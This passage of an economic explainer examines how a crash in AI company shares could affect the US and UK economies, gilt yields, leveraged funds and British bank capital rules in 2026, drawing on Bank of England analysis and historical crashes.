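Britain loses more in the Bank's scenario than the United States does in Furman's, even though the AI companies are mostly American, partly because the Bank assumed a much larger shock. The Bank also attributed about half of the British loss to credit spreads. Without that half, Britain would lose 1.1 points, not far from the 0.75 points that the United States loses over two years in Furman's simulation.

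In Furman's model, a bust is a boom in reverse, only faster. If the total value of shares rises by $1 trillion and then falls by the same amount, spending ends up roughly where it began. Real crashes often have larger effects than the booms before them, because borrowers can go bankrupt in a crash and nothing comparable happens in a boom. Furman described the simulation as one model and "not the definitive truth". Chinn warned that the uncertainty from a disorderly crash would reduce spending further, but he was also unsure of his forecast.

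The effect on growth also depends on why AI shares fall. In April the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) included the possibility that fierce competition would keep AI companies' profit margins low even if the technology made other businesses more productive. Shareholders would lose, but law firms and hospitals could buy AI services cheaply, and their gains would offset part of the damage. If AI shares fell because the technology did not work well enough, businesses would not make these gains, and governments and companies that had counted on faster growth would have to revise their plans. The Bank's scenario is closer to the second case, since it starts with investors lowering their expectations of both AI's profits and its effect on productivity.

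### 2000–2002 or 2008?

Two earlier crashes show that the economic damage depends heavily on who bears the losses. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the S&P 500 fell by 49% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite by 78%. American shareholders lost roughly $7 trillion, about two-thirds of a year's output. Yet the 2001 recession lasted only eight months, and output fell by less than 1%. Employment recovered more slowly, and unemployment kept rising until mid-2003.

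Most of the losses fell on people who had bought shares with their own money. Some telecommunications companies had borrowed heavily to build fibre-optic networks, and their lenders lost a lot when companies such as WorldCom failed, but the main banks survived. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. House prices kept rising, so many families that lost money on shares made money on their homes.

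In 2008 the losses began with American mortgages and fell on banks that had very little capital. Many banks had also financed long-term mortgage investments with loans they had to renew every few days or weeks. When their lenders refused to renew, the banks had to sell assets and cut credit to healthy companies. American output fell by about 4%, unemployment reached 10%, and the world economy shrank in 2009.

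In late 2026 an AI crash looked more likely to resemble the crash of 2000–2002 than that of 2008. Shareholders would take the largest losses, and the biggest borrowers had profitable older businesses. Most AI debt ran for more than ten years, so nervous investors could not simply demand their money back, as the banks' lenders had in effect done in 2008. The closest parallel is the telecommunications companies, which also borrowed long-term to build more capacity than customers turned out to need.

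Stephen Blyth, an external member of the FPC, told the Treasury Committee in July that the dot-com boom was a good comparison for the concentration and high valuations of AI shares. But he was particularly worried that debt and borrowing to buy shares were growing rapidly, because he thought both would make a crash more damaging.

Much of the disagreement about an AI crash is therefore about lenders. Those who expect a mild slowdown, as Furman does in his simulation, in effect assume that banks and funds can absorb their losses and keep lending. Those who fear something closer to 2008 point to how much private credit funds and hedge funds borrow from banks. The size of the AI industry alone can't settle this. The fall in shares that began in 2000 destroyed far more wealth than the first losses on American mortgages, but the mortgage losses caused the deeper recession.

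Central banks might also have less freedom to cut interest rates than in 2001. Furman described an American economy at full employment with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target, and the IMF did not expect US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to return to 2% until mid-2028. A crash would reduce inflation by weakening demand, so the Federal Reserve could still cut rates. But it might wait for inflation to fall before cutting as far and as fast as it did in 2001.

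If American households again lost wealth equal to two-thirds of a year's GDP, as they did in the dot-com crash, they would lose about $23 trillion in 2026. If they cut their annual spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $600 billion less a year, or 1.8% of GDP. In 2001, low interest rates and rising house prices softened the effect, but an AI crash would not necessarily come with either.

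### The effect on the United Kingdom

Britain makes few data-centre chips, so it would lose little from cancelled orders. A crash would hurt it mainly through financial markets. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the effect of a burst bubble was now so large that it "clearly would wash over" to Britain.

In the Bank of England's scenario, the fall in shares accounts for about 0.8 points (36%) of the 2.2 percentage points of lost British output, and wider credit spreads account for about 1.1 points (50%). The remaining 0.3 points probably include the effect of weaker trade, since Americans would buy fewer British goods and a weaker dollar would make those goods more expensive for them.

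Bailey said in the same hearing that the British economy had grown by around 1.5% a year over the previous 17 years. At that rate, it grows by about 2.3% in six quarters. If the whole loss arrived within the scenario's six quarters, the economy would end up about the same size as when the crash began, and output would probably fall in some quarters. The loss is still less than half the 5% contraction that the Bank used to test British banks in 2025, as the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported.

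An AI crash would hurt smaller and more indebted British companies most, particularly those that rely on private credit and other risky loans. Households' pension savings would fall, and some households would spend less, but household debt was low by historical standards. The average household or company was therefore better able to cope than in 2008, when British output went on to fall by about 6%.

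Bailey expected interest rates to adjust if a crash slowed the British economy. The Monetary Policy Committee had room to cut its main rate, which stood at 4% after a rise in November, but it was raising rates because of inflation. Prices had risen by 3.5% in the year to September, and the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) projected that inflation would reach around 5% by mid-2027, mostly because of energy costs.

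A weaker dollar would help with this, because oil is priced in dollars. At the exchange rates of summer 2026, a $100 barrel cost about £74, and a 10% rise in the pound would have lowered that to about £67. Falling demand would also hold down prices and wages. The committee could then cut rates sooner than its inflation forecast suggested, although lower rates would take time to reach households with fixed-rate mortgages.

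Britain could also lose future investment. It has the largest pipeline of planned data centres in Europe, and the Bank expected them to support growth if they were built. Much of the equipment would come from abroad, as it does in the United States, so if the projects were cancelled, Britain would mainly lose construction work and the later benefits of the computing capacity.

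## How could an AI crash move government bond yields?

The committee's September warning most likely referred to a rise in yields. In the July Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England wrote that disappointment with AI could prompt "a negative repricing in sovereign debt markets", meaning that bond prices would fall and yields would rise. The Bank was most concerned about countries with large, growing debts and economies that increasingly depended on AI.

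American government bond yields fell during the dot-com crash. The ten-year yield was over 6% when shares peaked in March 2000 and below 4% when they reached their low in October 2002. But the American government had a budget surplus in 2000, and inflation was not a serious worry. In 2026 most large governments were running deficits, and inflation was above target in Britain and the United States.

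### The two parts of a yield

The yield on a ten-year gilt has two parts. One is the average policy rate (the interest rate set by the central bank) that investors expect over the ten years. The other is the term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. They want it because the price of a long bond can fall a lot before the government repays it.

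A crash could push the two parts of a bond yield in opposite directions. Suppose a ten-year gilt yields 5%, of which 4% reflects expected policy rates and 1% is the term premium. If a crash led investors to expect rates averaging 3.25%, and the term premium rose to 1.25%, the yield would fall to 4.5%. But if inflation kept expected rates at 3.75% and the term premium doubled to 2%, the yield would rise to 5.75%.

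A bond's duration measures how much its price responds to its yield. A bond with a duration of 8 loses about 8% of its value when its yield rises by one percentage point. From a starting yield of 5%, its owner would gain about 4% if the yield fell to 4.5% and lose about 6% if it rose to 5.75%.

Nobody can observe the split directly. Economists estimate it from surveys and statistical models, which often disagree about the size of the term premium.

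### Why yields were so high in 2026

By the committee's September meeting, yields in several advanced economies were at levels not seen since 2008, and they were still near two-decade highs in November. In its November Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England attributed the rise in British yields mainly to higher expected policy rates rather than a higher term premium. Energy prices had pushed up inflation while the economy kept growing, so investors expected the Monetary Policy Committee to keep rates higher.

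Those expectations were reasonable. The committee left Bank Rate, its policy rate, unchanged in September, according to the Bank of England's *Bank rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026). On 4 November it voted 8–1 to raise the rate to 4%, and the Bank reported that the dissenter wanted a bigger increase.

Long-term bond yields depend on where investors expect interest rates to go, as well as on the current rate. Bank Rate was 5.25% for a year from August 2023, yet ten-year gilts yielded less than 5% because investors expected cuts.

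The causes differed between countries. The November report gave more weight to fiscal and political uncertainty in France, which would mostly raise the extra yield investors want for holding French bonds. By the summer, Japanese ten-year yields had reached levels last seen in 1997, partly because the Bank of Japan was moving away from very low interest rates.

Several longer-term changes were also putting upward pressure on term premiums. Governments were selling bonds at a historically high pace, while some of their most dependable investors were buying less. Many traditional British pension schemes have closed to new members and need fewer long gilts. The average maturity of the gilts that pension and liability-driven investment funds bought fell from around 25 years in 2018 to about 14 in 2026. The IMF estimated that investors who respond more strongly to prices, such as investment funds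 and foreign buyers, held at least half of American, Japanese, euro area and British government debt.

The supply of long-term bonds also affects yields. On 17 September, the Bank proposed to stop selling long-term gilts from its own holdings, and the government's borrowing costs fell (Lyon, 2026, *Borrowing costs fall after Bank 'surprises' markets with bond sale change*). The Bank also held interest rates that day, but it was the change to bond sales that surprised investors.

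If expected policy rates caused most of the rise in British yields, a crash could reverse much of it by weakening demand and inflation. Rate cuts would do less for a country whose yields were high because investors doubted its public finances.

### Why yields could fall

Many investors who sell shares in a crash buy government bonds, because they expect a government that borrows in its own currency to repay them. If bond prices usually rise when shares fall, bonds also insure investors against losses on shares, so investors accept a lower term premium.

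Government bonds can fail to offset losses on shares when inflation is high. In 2022 central banks raised interest rates sharply, and the S&P 500 fell by 19% while American government bonds lost about 12%. An AI crash would differ because weaker spending would bring inflation down, though high energy prices could still delay rate cuts.

Rate cuts affect short-term bond yields most. If investors came to expect Bank Rate to be 1.5 percentage points lower for three years and then return to its previous path, the two-year gilt yield would fall by about 1.5 points. The ten-year yield would fall by 0.45 points, because the cuts would cover only three of the ten years.

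In the first half of 2026, the hyperscalers sold roughly the same value of bonds as the British government. A crash would also reduce this competition for investors' money, though the Bank's July findings suggest the relief would be modest.

### Why yields could rise

In July the Bank wrote that markets expected AI-driven growth to help governments keep their debts sustainable. A crash could end that expectation and reduce tax revenue.

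A government's debt burden depends on the gap between the interest rate it pays and the growth rate of its economy, both including inflation. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP, pays 4% interest and covers all its other spending with taxes. If the economy also grows by 4% a year, debt stays at 100% of GDP. If growth slows to 3%, debt reaches about 110% of GDP after ten years. If the government also runs a deficit of 2% of GDP before interest, debt reaches about 131% of GDP over the same period.

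British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points in the Bank's crash scenario. If taxes take about 38p of every pound of output, the government would lose about £25 billion a year in revenue, or roughly 0.8% of GDP. It would have to borrow more, cut spending or raise other taxes while unemployment pushed up the cost of benefits.

Bank staff found that debt ratios rose in this scenario but that the American and British government bond markets kept working well. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been worse if those markets had come under pressure. The estimate of 2.2 points therefore leaves out the most dangerous kind of rise in yields, one that occurs while those markets are under pressure.

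Britain has some protection because the average maturity of its government debt is among the longest in the OECD. Higher yields increase the government's interest bill only as it sells new bonds and replaces old ones. But that protection is weakening as Britain and many other governments sell more short-term debt.

A rise in American yields could also spread to Britain, because the two countries' yields tend to move together. The committee warned in October 2025 that a loss of confidence in the Federal Reserve could cause a sharp repricing of American government debt, according to a Reuters story on bbc.bm. A crash could weaken that confidence if the Federal Reserve responded by cutting rates to support share prices while inflation was still above target. Investors might then demand a higher term premium on American bonds.

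Some investors would sell government bonds because they needed cash. A fund might have to repay departing customers or meet a margin call (a demand for cash or collateral to cover losses). Government bonds are usually the easiest assets to sell quickly, so investors may sell them even when they think the bonds are safe.

### How leverage forces sales

Hedge funds often borrow to profit from small differences in bond prices. In the cash-futures basis trade, a fund buys a gilt and sells a gilt future, a contract to deliver a gilt later at an agreed price. Suppose the fund makes 20p on each £100 gilt after financing costs. That is a return of only 0.2%, but if the fund borrows £98 of the £100, it earns 10% on its own £2.

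These trades usually help the market, because the funds buy gilts that others want to sell. A fall in gilt prices does not necessarily hurt a fund in the basis trade, since the fund gains on the future when it loses on the gilt. The fund gets into trouble if the two prices move apart or its lenders ask for their money back.

A fund that simply buys bonds with borrowed money has less protection. Suppose it has £20 million of capital and £100 million of bonds. After a 5% fall in bond prices, it must sell £20 million of bonds, leaving £75 million, to return to five times leverage. If the bonds have a duration of 8, a yield rise of just over 0.6 percentage points would cause that price fall.

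The amount a fund must sell equals its loss multiplied by one less than its target leverage. At five times leverage, each £1 million of losses leads to £4 million of sales. At 25 times, it leads to £24 million. Those sales can cause further losses. If sales by the fund with five times leverage push prices down by another 1%, it loses £0.75 million on its remaining bonds and must sell £3 million more.

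Hedge funds' net borrowing through gilt repo was about £100 billion in late 2025. It fell by around 40% by mid-April 2026, recovered to about £85 billion by the end of June, and then declined somewhat by November. Much of the borrowing lasted between one night and one week, so lenders could quickly withdraw by not renewing it. A few funds accounted for much of the risk, and they made similar trades in several countries.

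An AI crash could lead to gilt sales even if nothing had gone wrong in the gilt market, because hedge funds that lost money on shares might sell gilts to pay their lenders.

### March 2020 and September 2022

As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, investors rushed into safe bonds, and the ten-year American yield fell to about 0.5% on 9 March. Then they began selling those bonds for cash, and by 18 March the yield had risen to about 1.2%, even though share prices were still falling. Foreign investors and mutual funds each sold well over $200 billion of American government debt that quarter, and hedge funds unwound basis trades.

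Demands for collateral, known as margin, worsened the cash shortage. Traders had to give British clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, roughly £14 billion more in initial margin, raising the total held by about 31% to £58 billion. Average daily calls for variation margin, which covers losses as prices move, were five times as high as in January and February.

Central banks ended the panic by buying bonds. The Federal Reserve bought about $1.4 trillion of American government debt between mid-March and the end of April. On 19 March the Bank of England announced it would buy £200 billion of bonds, mostly gilts.

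The gilt crisis of September 2022 was smaller but more sudden. After the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, the yield on thirty-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in less than a week. Liability-driven investment funds had to sell gilts to reduce their leverage. The Bank offered to buy up to £65 billion of gilts but needed to buy only £19.3 billion, and had sold them all by January 2023.

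In the spring of 2026, the gilt market kept working even though hedge funds sold about twice as many gilts as pension funds and insurers had sold before the Bank intervened in 2022. The war in the Middle East had changed investors' expectations for interest rates, and the funds were closing trades that depended on lower rates.

| | September 2022, before the Bank intervened | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
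| Main sellers | Pension funds and insurers | Hedge funds |
| Value of gilts sold | About half the 2026 amount | About twice the 2022 amount |
| Interest rate risk sold | About 80% of the 2026 amount | About 1.25 times the 2022 amount |
| Time taken | One week | About a month |
| Margin calls on interest rate derivatives | About £13 billion during the crisis | About £0.4 billion from 27 February to 9 March |
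| Bank of England emergency purchases | £19.3 billion | None |

The sellers in 2022 sold gilts about twice as fast as the hedge funds did in 2026. They also sold longer bonds, whose prices are more sensitive to yields, so buyers had to take on interest rate risk more than three times as fast. This supports the committee's view that the speed of an adjustment matters as much as its size.

In 2026, asset managers, insurers and pension funds bought many of the gilts, and some hedge funds bought too. Liability-driven investment funds had larger reserves than in 2022 because regulators had tightened the rules. Money market funds, where companies and investors keep spare cash, lent record amounts through repo.

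A worse shock might have scared off the lenders. In an earlier exercise, the Bank asked banks and investment firms how they would behave in a severe crisis. Banks said they would lend for shorter periods, demand more security and choose their borrowers more carefully. At that time, hedge funds lent more cash than they borrowed in the gilt repo market, but they have since become net borrowers, so the same response would probably do more damage in 2026.

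### The rise in French yields

The rise in French yields was a more recent test of whether forced selling would spread. The November Financial Stability Report said that hedge funds reducing their leverage had contributed to the rise. Some of the most heavily leveraged funds in the gilt market also borrow a lot against other countries' bonds, so losses on French bonds could have led them to sell gilts.

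The Bank found only limited spillovers from French bonds to other markets, and the gap between buying and selling prices for gilts stayed within its historical range. This is encouraging, but investors' worries were specific to French politics and public finances. If an AI crash damaged growth everywhere, funds might lose money in several bond markets at once and have fewer places to find buyers.

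The evidence on the hedge funds' role is also fairly weak. The Bank relied on market intelligence, which largely means what traders and investors tell its staff. It did not estimate how much of the rise in French yields the funds caused.

### Making gilt repo safer

In a repo, the borrower sells a bond to the lender and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. The difference is the interest on the loan. Lenders can protect themselves with a haircut, which means lending less than the bond is worth. With a 2% haircut, a fund can borrow £98 against a £100 gilt and must provide the other £2 itself.

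Many lenders ask for almost no haircut. Lee Foulger, a Bank official, questioned how prudent this was in a speech covered by Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech on the strengthening the resilience of the gilt repo market*. Repo lenders that ask for no haircut set no limit on a fund's leverage. They may start demanding haircuts only in a crisis, when borrowers can least afford them. On £85 billion of borrowing, a sudden 2% haircut would require funds to find £1.7 billion or sell gilts.

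In September 2025 the Bank of England's *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* set out two possible reforms for discussion. One was a minimum haircut, which would make funds put up some of their own money from the start. The other was greater use of central clearing, in which a clearing house borrows from every lender and lends to every borrower. If a hedge fund failed, the clearing house would cover the loss from the collateral it had collected, so the fund's lenders would have less reason to panic.

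Market participants agreed that the gilt repo market needed to be more resilient, but they worried about the cost and side effects of the reforms, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE feedback statement on enhancing the resilience of the UK gilt repo* (2026). Many said clearing was still too difficult to access. AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds, reported that most opposed making either measure compulsory, partly because the necessary infrastructure did not exist.

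Pension schemes have a particular objection, because they use repo to reduce risk. Insight Investment, which manages money for pension schemes, gives the example of a scheme that owes its members £100 and has £50 in gilts and £50 in assets with higher expected returns. If interest rates fall, the value of the pensions it owes rises, but its gilts match only half of the increase. The scheme can borrow £50 against its gilts to buy £50 more, so that they match the whole increase.

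Insight estimated that such schemes might have as much as £300 billion of gilt repo, far more than official data suggested. A 2% haircut on that amount would tie up £6 billion. Insight's clients would bear some of the cost, so it has an interest in opposing the reforms. But if its estimate is right, the authorities have been underestimating how much investors borrow against gilts, which strengthens the case for better data.

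Central clearing would reduce the risk that a hedge fund's lender refuses to renew a loan, but the fund could face a large margin call instead. Clearing houses demand more collateral when markets become volatile, as they did in March 2020.

The bond industry would prefer milder changes. At a meeting reported in ICMA's *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* (2026), members of the trade association recommended that borrowers disclose more about their leverage and that the Bank and the FCA share more information. They also wanted easier clearing for non-bank investors. Better information could help lenders avoid the riskiest funds, but it would not stop lenders from withdrawing at the same time.

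In *Gilt edged resilience*, the Bank of England accepted that the reforms were complicated but insisted that "doing nothing is not an option". It noted that the United States was already planning to make clearing compulsory for trades in its government debt. The Bank will publish revised proposals in early 2027, according to Central Banking's *UK markets say ‘no’ to mandatory haircuts and clearing*.

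The Bank of England already has an emergency tool, the Contingent NBFI Repo Facility, which opened for applications in January 2025. In a severe gilt crisis, the Bank can use it to lend cash directly to insurers, pension funds and liability-driven investment funds, with gilts as security. These investors could raise cash without selling their gilts, and the Bank might not have to buy bonds while trying to reduce inflation. Hedge funds cannot use the facility, so it would not stop them from selling gilts after an AI crash, but it could keep other investors from having to sell at the same time.

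## Why might several risks strike at once, and could UK banks cope?

Several financial risks can cause losses at once because the same banks lend to many funds, the funds own many of the same assets, and one event can hurt them all. British banks looked strong enough in late 2026 to survive an AI crash, but it was less certain that they would keep lending to financial markets during one. The FPC was planning to loosen a rule that limits such lending.

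### How one shock can cause several losses

A joint crisis can become more likely even if no single risk has grown. Suppose a crash in AI shares, a sell-off in gilts and a wave of private credit defaults each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If they were unrelated, the chance of all three in the same year would be 0.1%. Now suppose a severe energy shock also has a 10% chance of happening. With the shock, the chance of each event is 50%, and without it, 5.6%. Each event still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now about 1.3%, more than twelve times as high.

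The 2026 energy shock began after war broke out in the Middle East in late February. Oil cost around $100 a barrel for several months, compared with an average of about $68 over the previous decade. Investors came to expect higher interest rates, which pushed down bond prices. Higher rates also increase indebted companies' interest bills and make an AI company's distant profits worth less today. In its November Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England added that higher costs and interest rates were using up some households' spare money.

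AI has created new links between industries. A bank might once have treated a loan to an electricity company and a loan to a technology company as unrelated risks. If the electricity company is now expanding to supply data centres, both loans depend on demand for AI. In July the Bank of England warned financial firms to check whether their risk models reflected such changes.

### Common lenders, common holdings and margin calls

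Market Financial Solutions, a British non-bank mortgage lender, defaulted in February 2026 amid allegations of fraud. Some UK banks that had helped finance it lost money. Some banks then looked more closely at their other loans to private markets, and the Bank of England thought this could make it harder for companies to get credit. A sound company can lose access to credit because its lender has lost money on another borrower.

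Banks are also linked to other financial companies through significant risk transfers, deals in which investors agree to cover some of the losses on a bank's loans. These deals cover about 4% of the major UK banks' loans. Investors have so far provided collateral upfront, which protects the bank if an investor fails. But some investors borrow to take part, and if they borrow from banks, part of the risk returns to the banking system.

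When investors own the same shares, one fund's sales lower the value of the others' holdings, and those who have borrowed may face margin calls. Losses spread less when investors have different positions. In March 2026, for example, hedge funds had to pay margin on bets that interest rates would fall, while insurers and pension funds gained on contracts that protected them against inflation. Non-bank investors as a whole therefore had less need to sell assets.

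### How prime brokerage works

Suppose a hedge fund buys £100 million of chip shares with £25 million of its own money and £75 million borrowed from its prime broker, a bank. The bank keeps the shares as collateral and requires the fund's stake to be at least 20% of their value. If the shares fall by 15%, they are worth £85 million and the fund's stake is £10 million, or about 12%. The bank demands £7 million to bring the stake back to 20%.

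If the fund cannot pay, the bank can sell the shares, and it loses nothing as long as it gets at least £75 million for them. But if prices fall another 15% before it finishes selling, it gets only about £72 million and loses almost £3 million. The main danger to the bank is therefore that prices fall too fast for it to collect margin or sell the collateral.

A fund can make the same bet without borrowing cash. In an equity derivative such as a total return swap, the bank pays the fund any gain on the shares and the fund pays the bank any loss. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so if the fund fails, the bank is left with shares to sell in a falling market.

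In July the Bank of England reported that hedge funds' equity prime brokerage balances had risen by around 40% worldwide in a year, to a record. Part of the increase may reflect higher share prices, because funds must then borrow more to buy the same number of shares. But the Bank concluded that leverage had risen significantly, and traders told its staff that hedge funds had concentrated their holdings in industries such as semiconductors. UK banks' lending against shares and their equity derivatives with hedge funds had both grown, according to the Bank's data.

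Leveraged exchange-traded funds were a smaller concern. They held around $200 billion in the United States, compared with about $15 trillion in ordinary share funds. But they buy on days when the market rises and sell on days when it falls, so they can deepen a sharp fall more than their size suggests.

### From one fund to its banks and other funds

The best-known example of a prime brokerage failure is Archegos, an American firm that managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune. It used derivatives with several banks to make huge bets on a few shares. When those shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not meet its margin calls, and its banks lost more than $10 billion between them, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. Each bank saw its own dealings with Archegos but not the firm's total positions. The banks that sold first generally lost least.

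Other funds can suffer even if they never dealt with the one that failed. The bank's sales push down the price of shares they also own. The bank may then ask all its hedge fund clients for more margin, including those with no losses, or stop renewing their loans.

Losses on shares can also spread to gilts if funds sell gilts to cover them. To estimate how likely this is, Bank of England staff use trading data to identify funds active in both markets, then ask their managers how much they would be willing to lose before cutting their positions. Answers given in calm conditions may not match what managers would do in a crash, especially if lenders forced them to sell.

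Bank of England staff studied banks' own estimates of how likely their clients were to default. Hedge funds from offshore financial centres were riskier on this measure than other non-bank firms in UK markets. The pattern was clearest for funds linked to the Cayman Islands.

### Could the banks absorb the losses?

The Bank's latest full stress test, in 2025, combined a deep recession with a sharp rise in energy prices. The July *Financial Stability Report* showed that the test was much harsher than anything the Bank considered in its April 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*.

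| | 2025 stress test | Harshest April 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak oil price per barrel | $160 | $130 |
| Peak gas price per therm | 420p | 211p |
| Lowest annual growth in British output | −4.6% | 0.3% |
| Peak inflation | 10% | 6.2% |
| Peak unemployment | 8.5% | 5.7% |

The Bank concluded that the major UK banks could withstand the 2025 scenario and keep lending to households and businesses. It also judged that the test covered the economic damage in its AI crash scenario.

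The banks' finances changed little after the test. In the first quarter of 2026, the major banks' common equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital, mostly money from shareholders and retained profits, was 14.2% of their risk-weighted assets, down from 14.4% six months earlier. Risk-weighted assets count safer loans at less than full value. The banks also had 142% of the liquid assets that regulators require them to hold against a month of heavy withdrawals.

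Profits are a bank's first protection against losses, because it can cover losses from earnings before it uses any capital. Financial News reported that UK banks' annual return on tangible equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital, excluding items such as goodwill) rose from 15.3% in the first quarter to 17.1% in the second. Few borrowers were failing to repay, but a recession would increase defaults and reduce profits at the same time.

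Figures in Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) imply that the major banks have about £1.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets. At a CET1 ratio of 14.2%, they hold about £227 billion of CET1 capital. If they alone bore another Archegos-sized loss of $10 billion, or about £7.5 billion, their combined capital ratio would fall by roughly half a percentage point. The banking system could easily absorb that, but a single bank that took most of the loss might be in serious trouble.

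The stress test is weaker evidence about markets. It predates much of the rise in prime brokerage that the Bank reported in July. The comparison with the AI crash scenario covers only the effect on the economy, and the scenario assumed the gilt market would keep working.

Banks can also protect themselves in ways that hurt others. In the Bank of England's earlier exercise on a market crisis, many hedge funds and liability-driven investment funds said they would have to close positions if banks cut their repo lending. A bank that refused to renew these loans would be safer, but the funds' sales could push down gilt prices. So all the major banks could pass a stress test while the gilt market broke down.

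### The exercise on private markets

The Bank is using a separate exercise to study private credit and private equity, in which funds buy companies. It launched the exercise in December 2025 with 46 institutions, including banks, insurers and 17 large asset managers. The managers provided data on more than 520 British companies that they owned or lent to. The typical company had debts about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

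On 19 June 2026 the Bank published a scenario of a severe global downturn, about as harsh as those in its bank stress tests. Each participating institution must estimate its losses and describe what it would do, such as selling assets or refusing to refinance a loan. Bank staff then combine the answers to see whether actions that make sense for each institution would make the downturn worse for everyone. The Bank does not pass or fail individual firms.

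The early data were partly reassuring. Only around 5% of the private credit in the exercise falls due by the end of 2027, and about half of the funds appeared to use little or no borrowing secured on their assets. But half of the loans fall due by 2030, the end of the scenario, when refinancing might be difficult. Investors in just under a quarter of the private credit could also ask for their money back at regular intervals.

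The Bank expects to publish interim findings, then a final report in the first half of 2027. The report will contain little about loans for data centres, because the exercise concentrates on ordinary companies and excludes infrastructure and commercial property.

### Why the capital buffer stayed at 2%

In September the FPC kept the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) at 2%, despite its warning. The Bank of England had explained in the record of the FPC's June meeting that British households and companies had fairly low debts, and that banks showed no sign of restricting loans to protect their capital. In the third quarter, banks' new lending to households and businesses was 9% higher than a year earlier, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

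The FPC sets the UK buffer according to possible losses on British lending, which helps explain the decision. A higher rate would do little to discourage a bank from lending to a Cayman Islands fund that buys American chip shares.

### The lower capital benchmark

The FPC has a benchmark for how much Tier 1 capital the banking system should have to hold. Tier 1 consists of CET1 and certain bonds that can also absorb losses. In December 2025 the committee cut the benchmark from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. According to the Bank of England, it did this because banks' assets had become less risky on average by the regulators' measures, some banks had become less important to the system, and banks had got better at measuring risk.

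Lower risk weights reduce the capital a bank needs even if the benchmark does not change. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of loans with an average risk weight of 40%. With a benchmark of 14%, it needs £5.6 billion of capital. If the average weight falls to 35%, it needs £4.9 billion, and at the new benchmark of 13% it needs about £4.6 billion. A lower requirement is reasonable if the loans are safer. The FPC found some evidence that they were, but it also noted growth in complex and opaque lending, whose risks are harder to measure.

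The committee completed its review in November 2026. Together, its 2026 proposals would reduce the major banks' Tier 1 requirements by about half a percentage point in normal times, or at least £8 billion of capital. The Bank estimated that this could support £175 billion of new lending if banks used all of it for loans. Britain's largest domestically focused lenders would need less capital, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026). The committee wrote that cutting requirements "much further would risk financial instability".

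### The leverage ratio reform

Because the leverage ratio ignores how risky a bank's assets are, it protects against mistakes in the risk weights. Hedge fund loans backed by good collateral often have low risk weights, so the leverage ratio can limit this lending more than the risk-weighted rules do.

In June the FPC proposed to correct an unintended effect of an earlier decision. In 2019 it raised the normal level of the CCyB from 1% to 2% and reduced other risk-weighted requirements to compensate. But a higher CCyB also raises the leverage requirement, and the committee did not reduce that requirement to match. This most affected banks that lend mainly in Britain.

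Suppose a large bank lends only in Britain and has a 2% buffer because it is important to the financial system. Its leverage requirement would change as follows.

| Part of the requirement | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3.25% | 3% |
| Countercyclical buffer | 0.7% (35% of the 2% CCyB) | None |
| Buffer for systemically important banks | 0.7% (35% of 2%) | 1% (50% of 2%) |
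| New general buffer | None | 0.25% |
| Total | 4.65% | 4.25% |

The FPC could cut the new general buffer to zero in a crisis or raise it if risks grew. The reform would lower the required leverage ratio across the large banks by about 0.2 percentage points.

FPC members disagreed about how much this mattered. In June, some feared that hedge funds and other investors would end up with more leverage, and thought certain firms would probably need extra restrictions. Most thought the benefits outweighed the costs and the effect on markets would be fairly small. Randall Kroszner, an external member, told MPs on the Treasury Committee in July that a change of 0.2 points did not seem material to him.

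The change looks larger from a bank's point of view because, if its required ratio falls from 4% to 3.8%, the same capital can support about 5% more assets. This is in line with the FPC's September estimate for banks with large markets businesses. By then, the committee had also found that the reform could increase hedge funds' leverage through equity prime brokerage.

### The dispute over easing the rules

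The Bank published the leverage proposals on 7 July, the same day it warned about rising leverage in stock markets. Norman (2026), in *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning*, presented the two as in tension. A week later, several MPs questioned Bailey and other FPC members about it.

Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, asked whether the drive for deregulation and growth was a risk to financial stability. Chris Coghlan recalled that banks had also asked for lower capital requirements before 2008, and then "blew up the global economy". Stephen Blyth, another external FPC member, said academics and bank analysts in particular had told the Bank that capital requirements should be higher.

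The banks want larger cuts to their capital requirements. John Glen, an MP, said they had complained that the real requirement for major British banks was closer to 14.25% than 13%, and that some claimed they had to hold 1.9 percentage points more capital than their American competitors. Bailey replied that requirements would fall as Britain adopted new international rules, and that some banks had to hold extra capital because they managed risk badly. Kroszner said accounting differences made comparisons with the United States difficult. Bailey also rejected the banks' request to leave gilts out of the leverage ratio, because international standards did not allow it.

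In an October letter, the Chancellor, John Healey, asked the FPC to deliver the reforms "as quickly as possible" and to deal with overlapping requirements on British lending, according to HM Treasury. The FPC announced a plan for those overlaps in November, but in June it had already scheduled that work, so the plan isn't evidence that it gave in to political pressure.

Bailey's main reply to the critics was that the reforms corrected flaws in the rules without abandoning the standards set after 2008. He also rejected what he called the "lump of capital" argument that banks have a fixed amount of capital and can lend more only if regulators let them spread it further. Profitable banks can keep some of their earnings to support new loans.

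This is a good answer to banks that want much lower requirements, but it weakens the case for the Bank's own cuts. The major banks paid shareholders £7.7 billion in dividends and share buybacks in the first quarter of 2026, almost as much as the £8 billion of capital that the reforms would release. If they had wanted to lend more, they could have kept some of that money. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) notes that they may also pay out the released capital.

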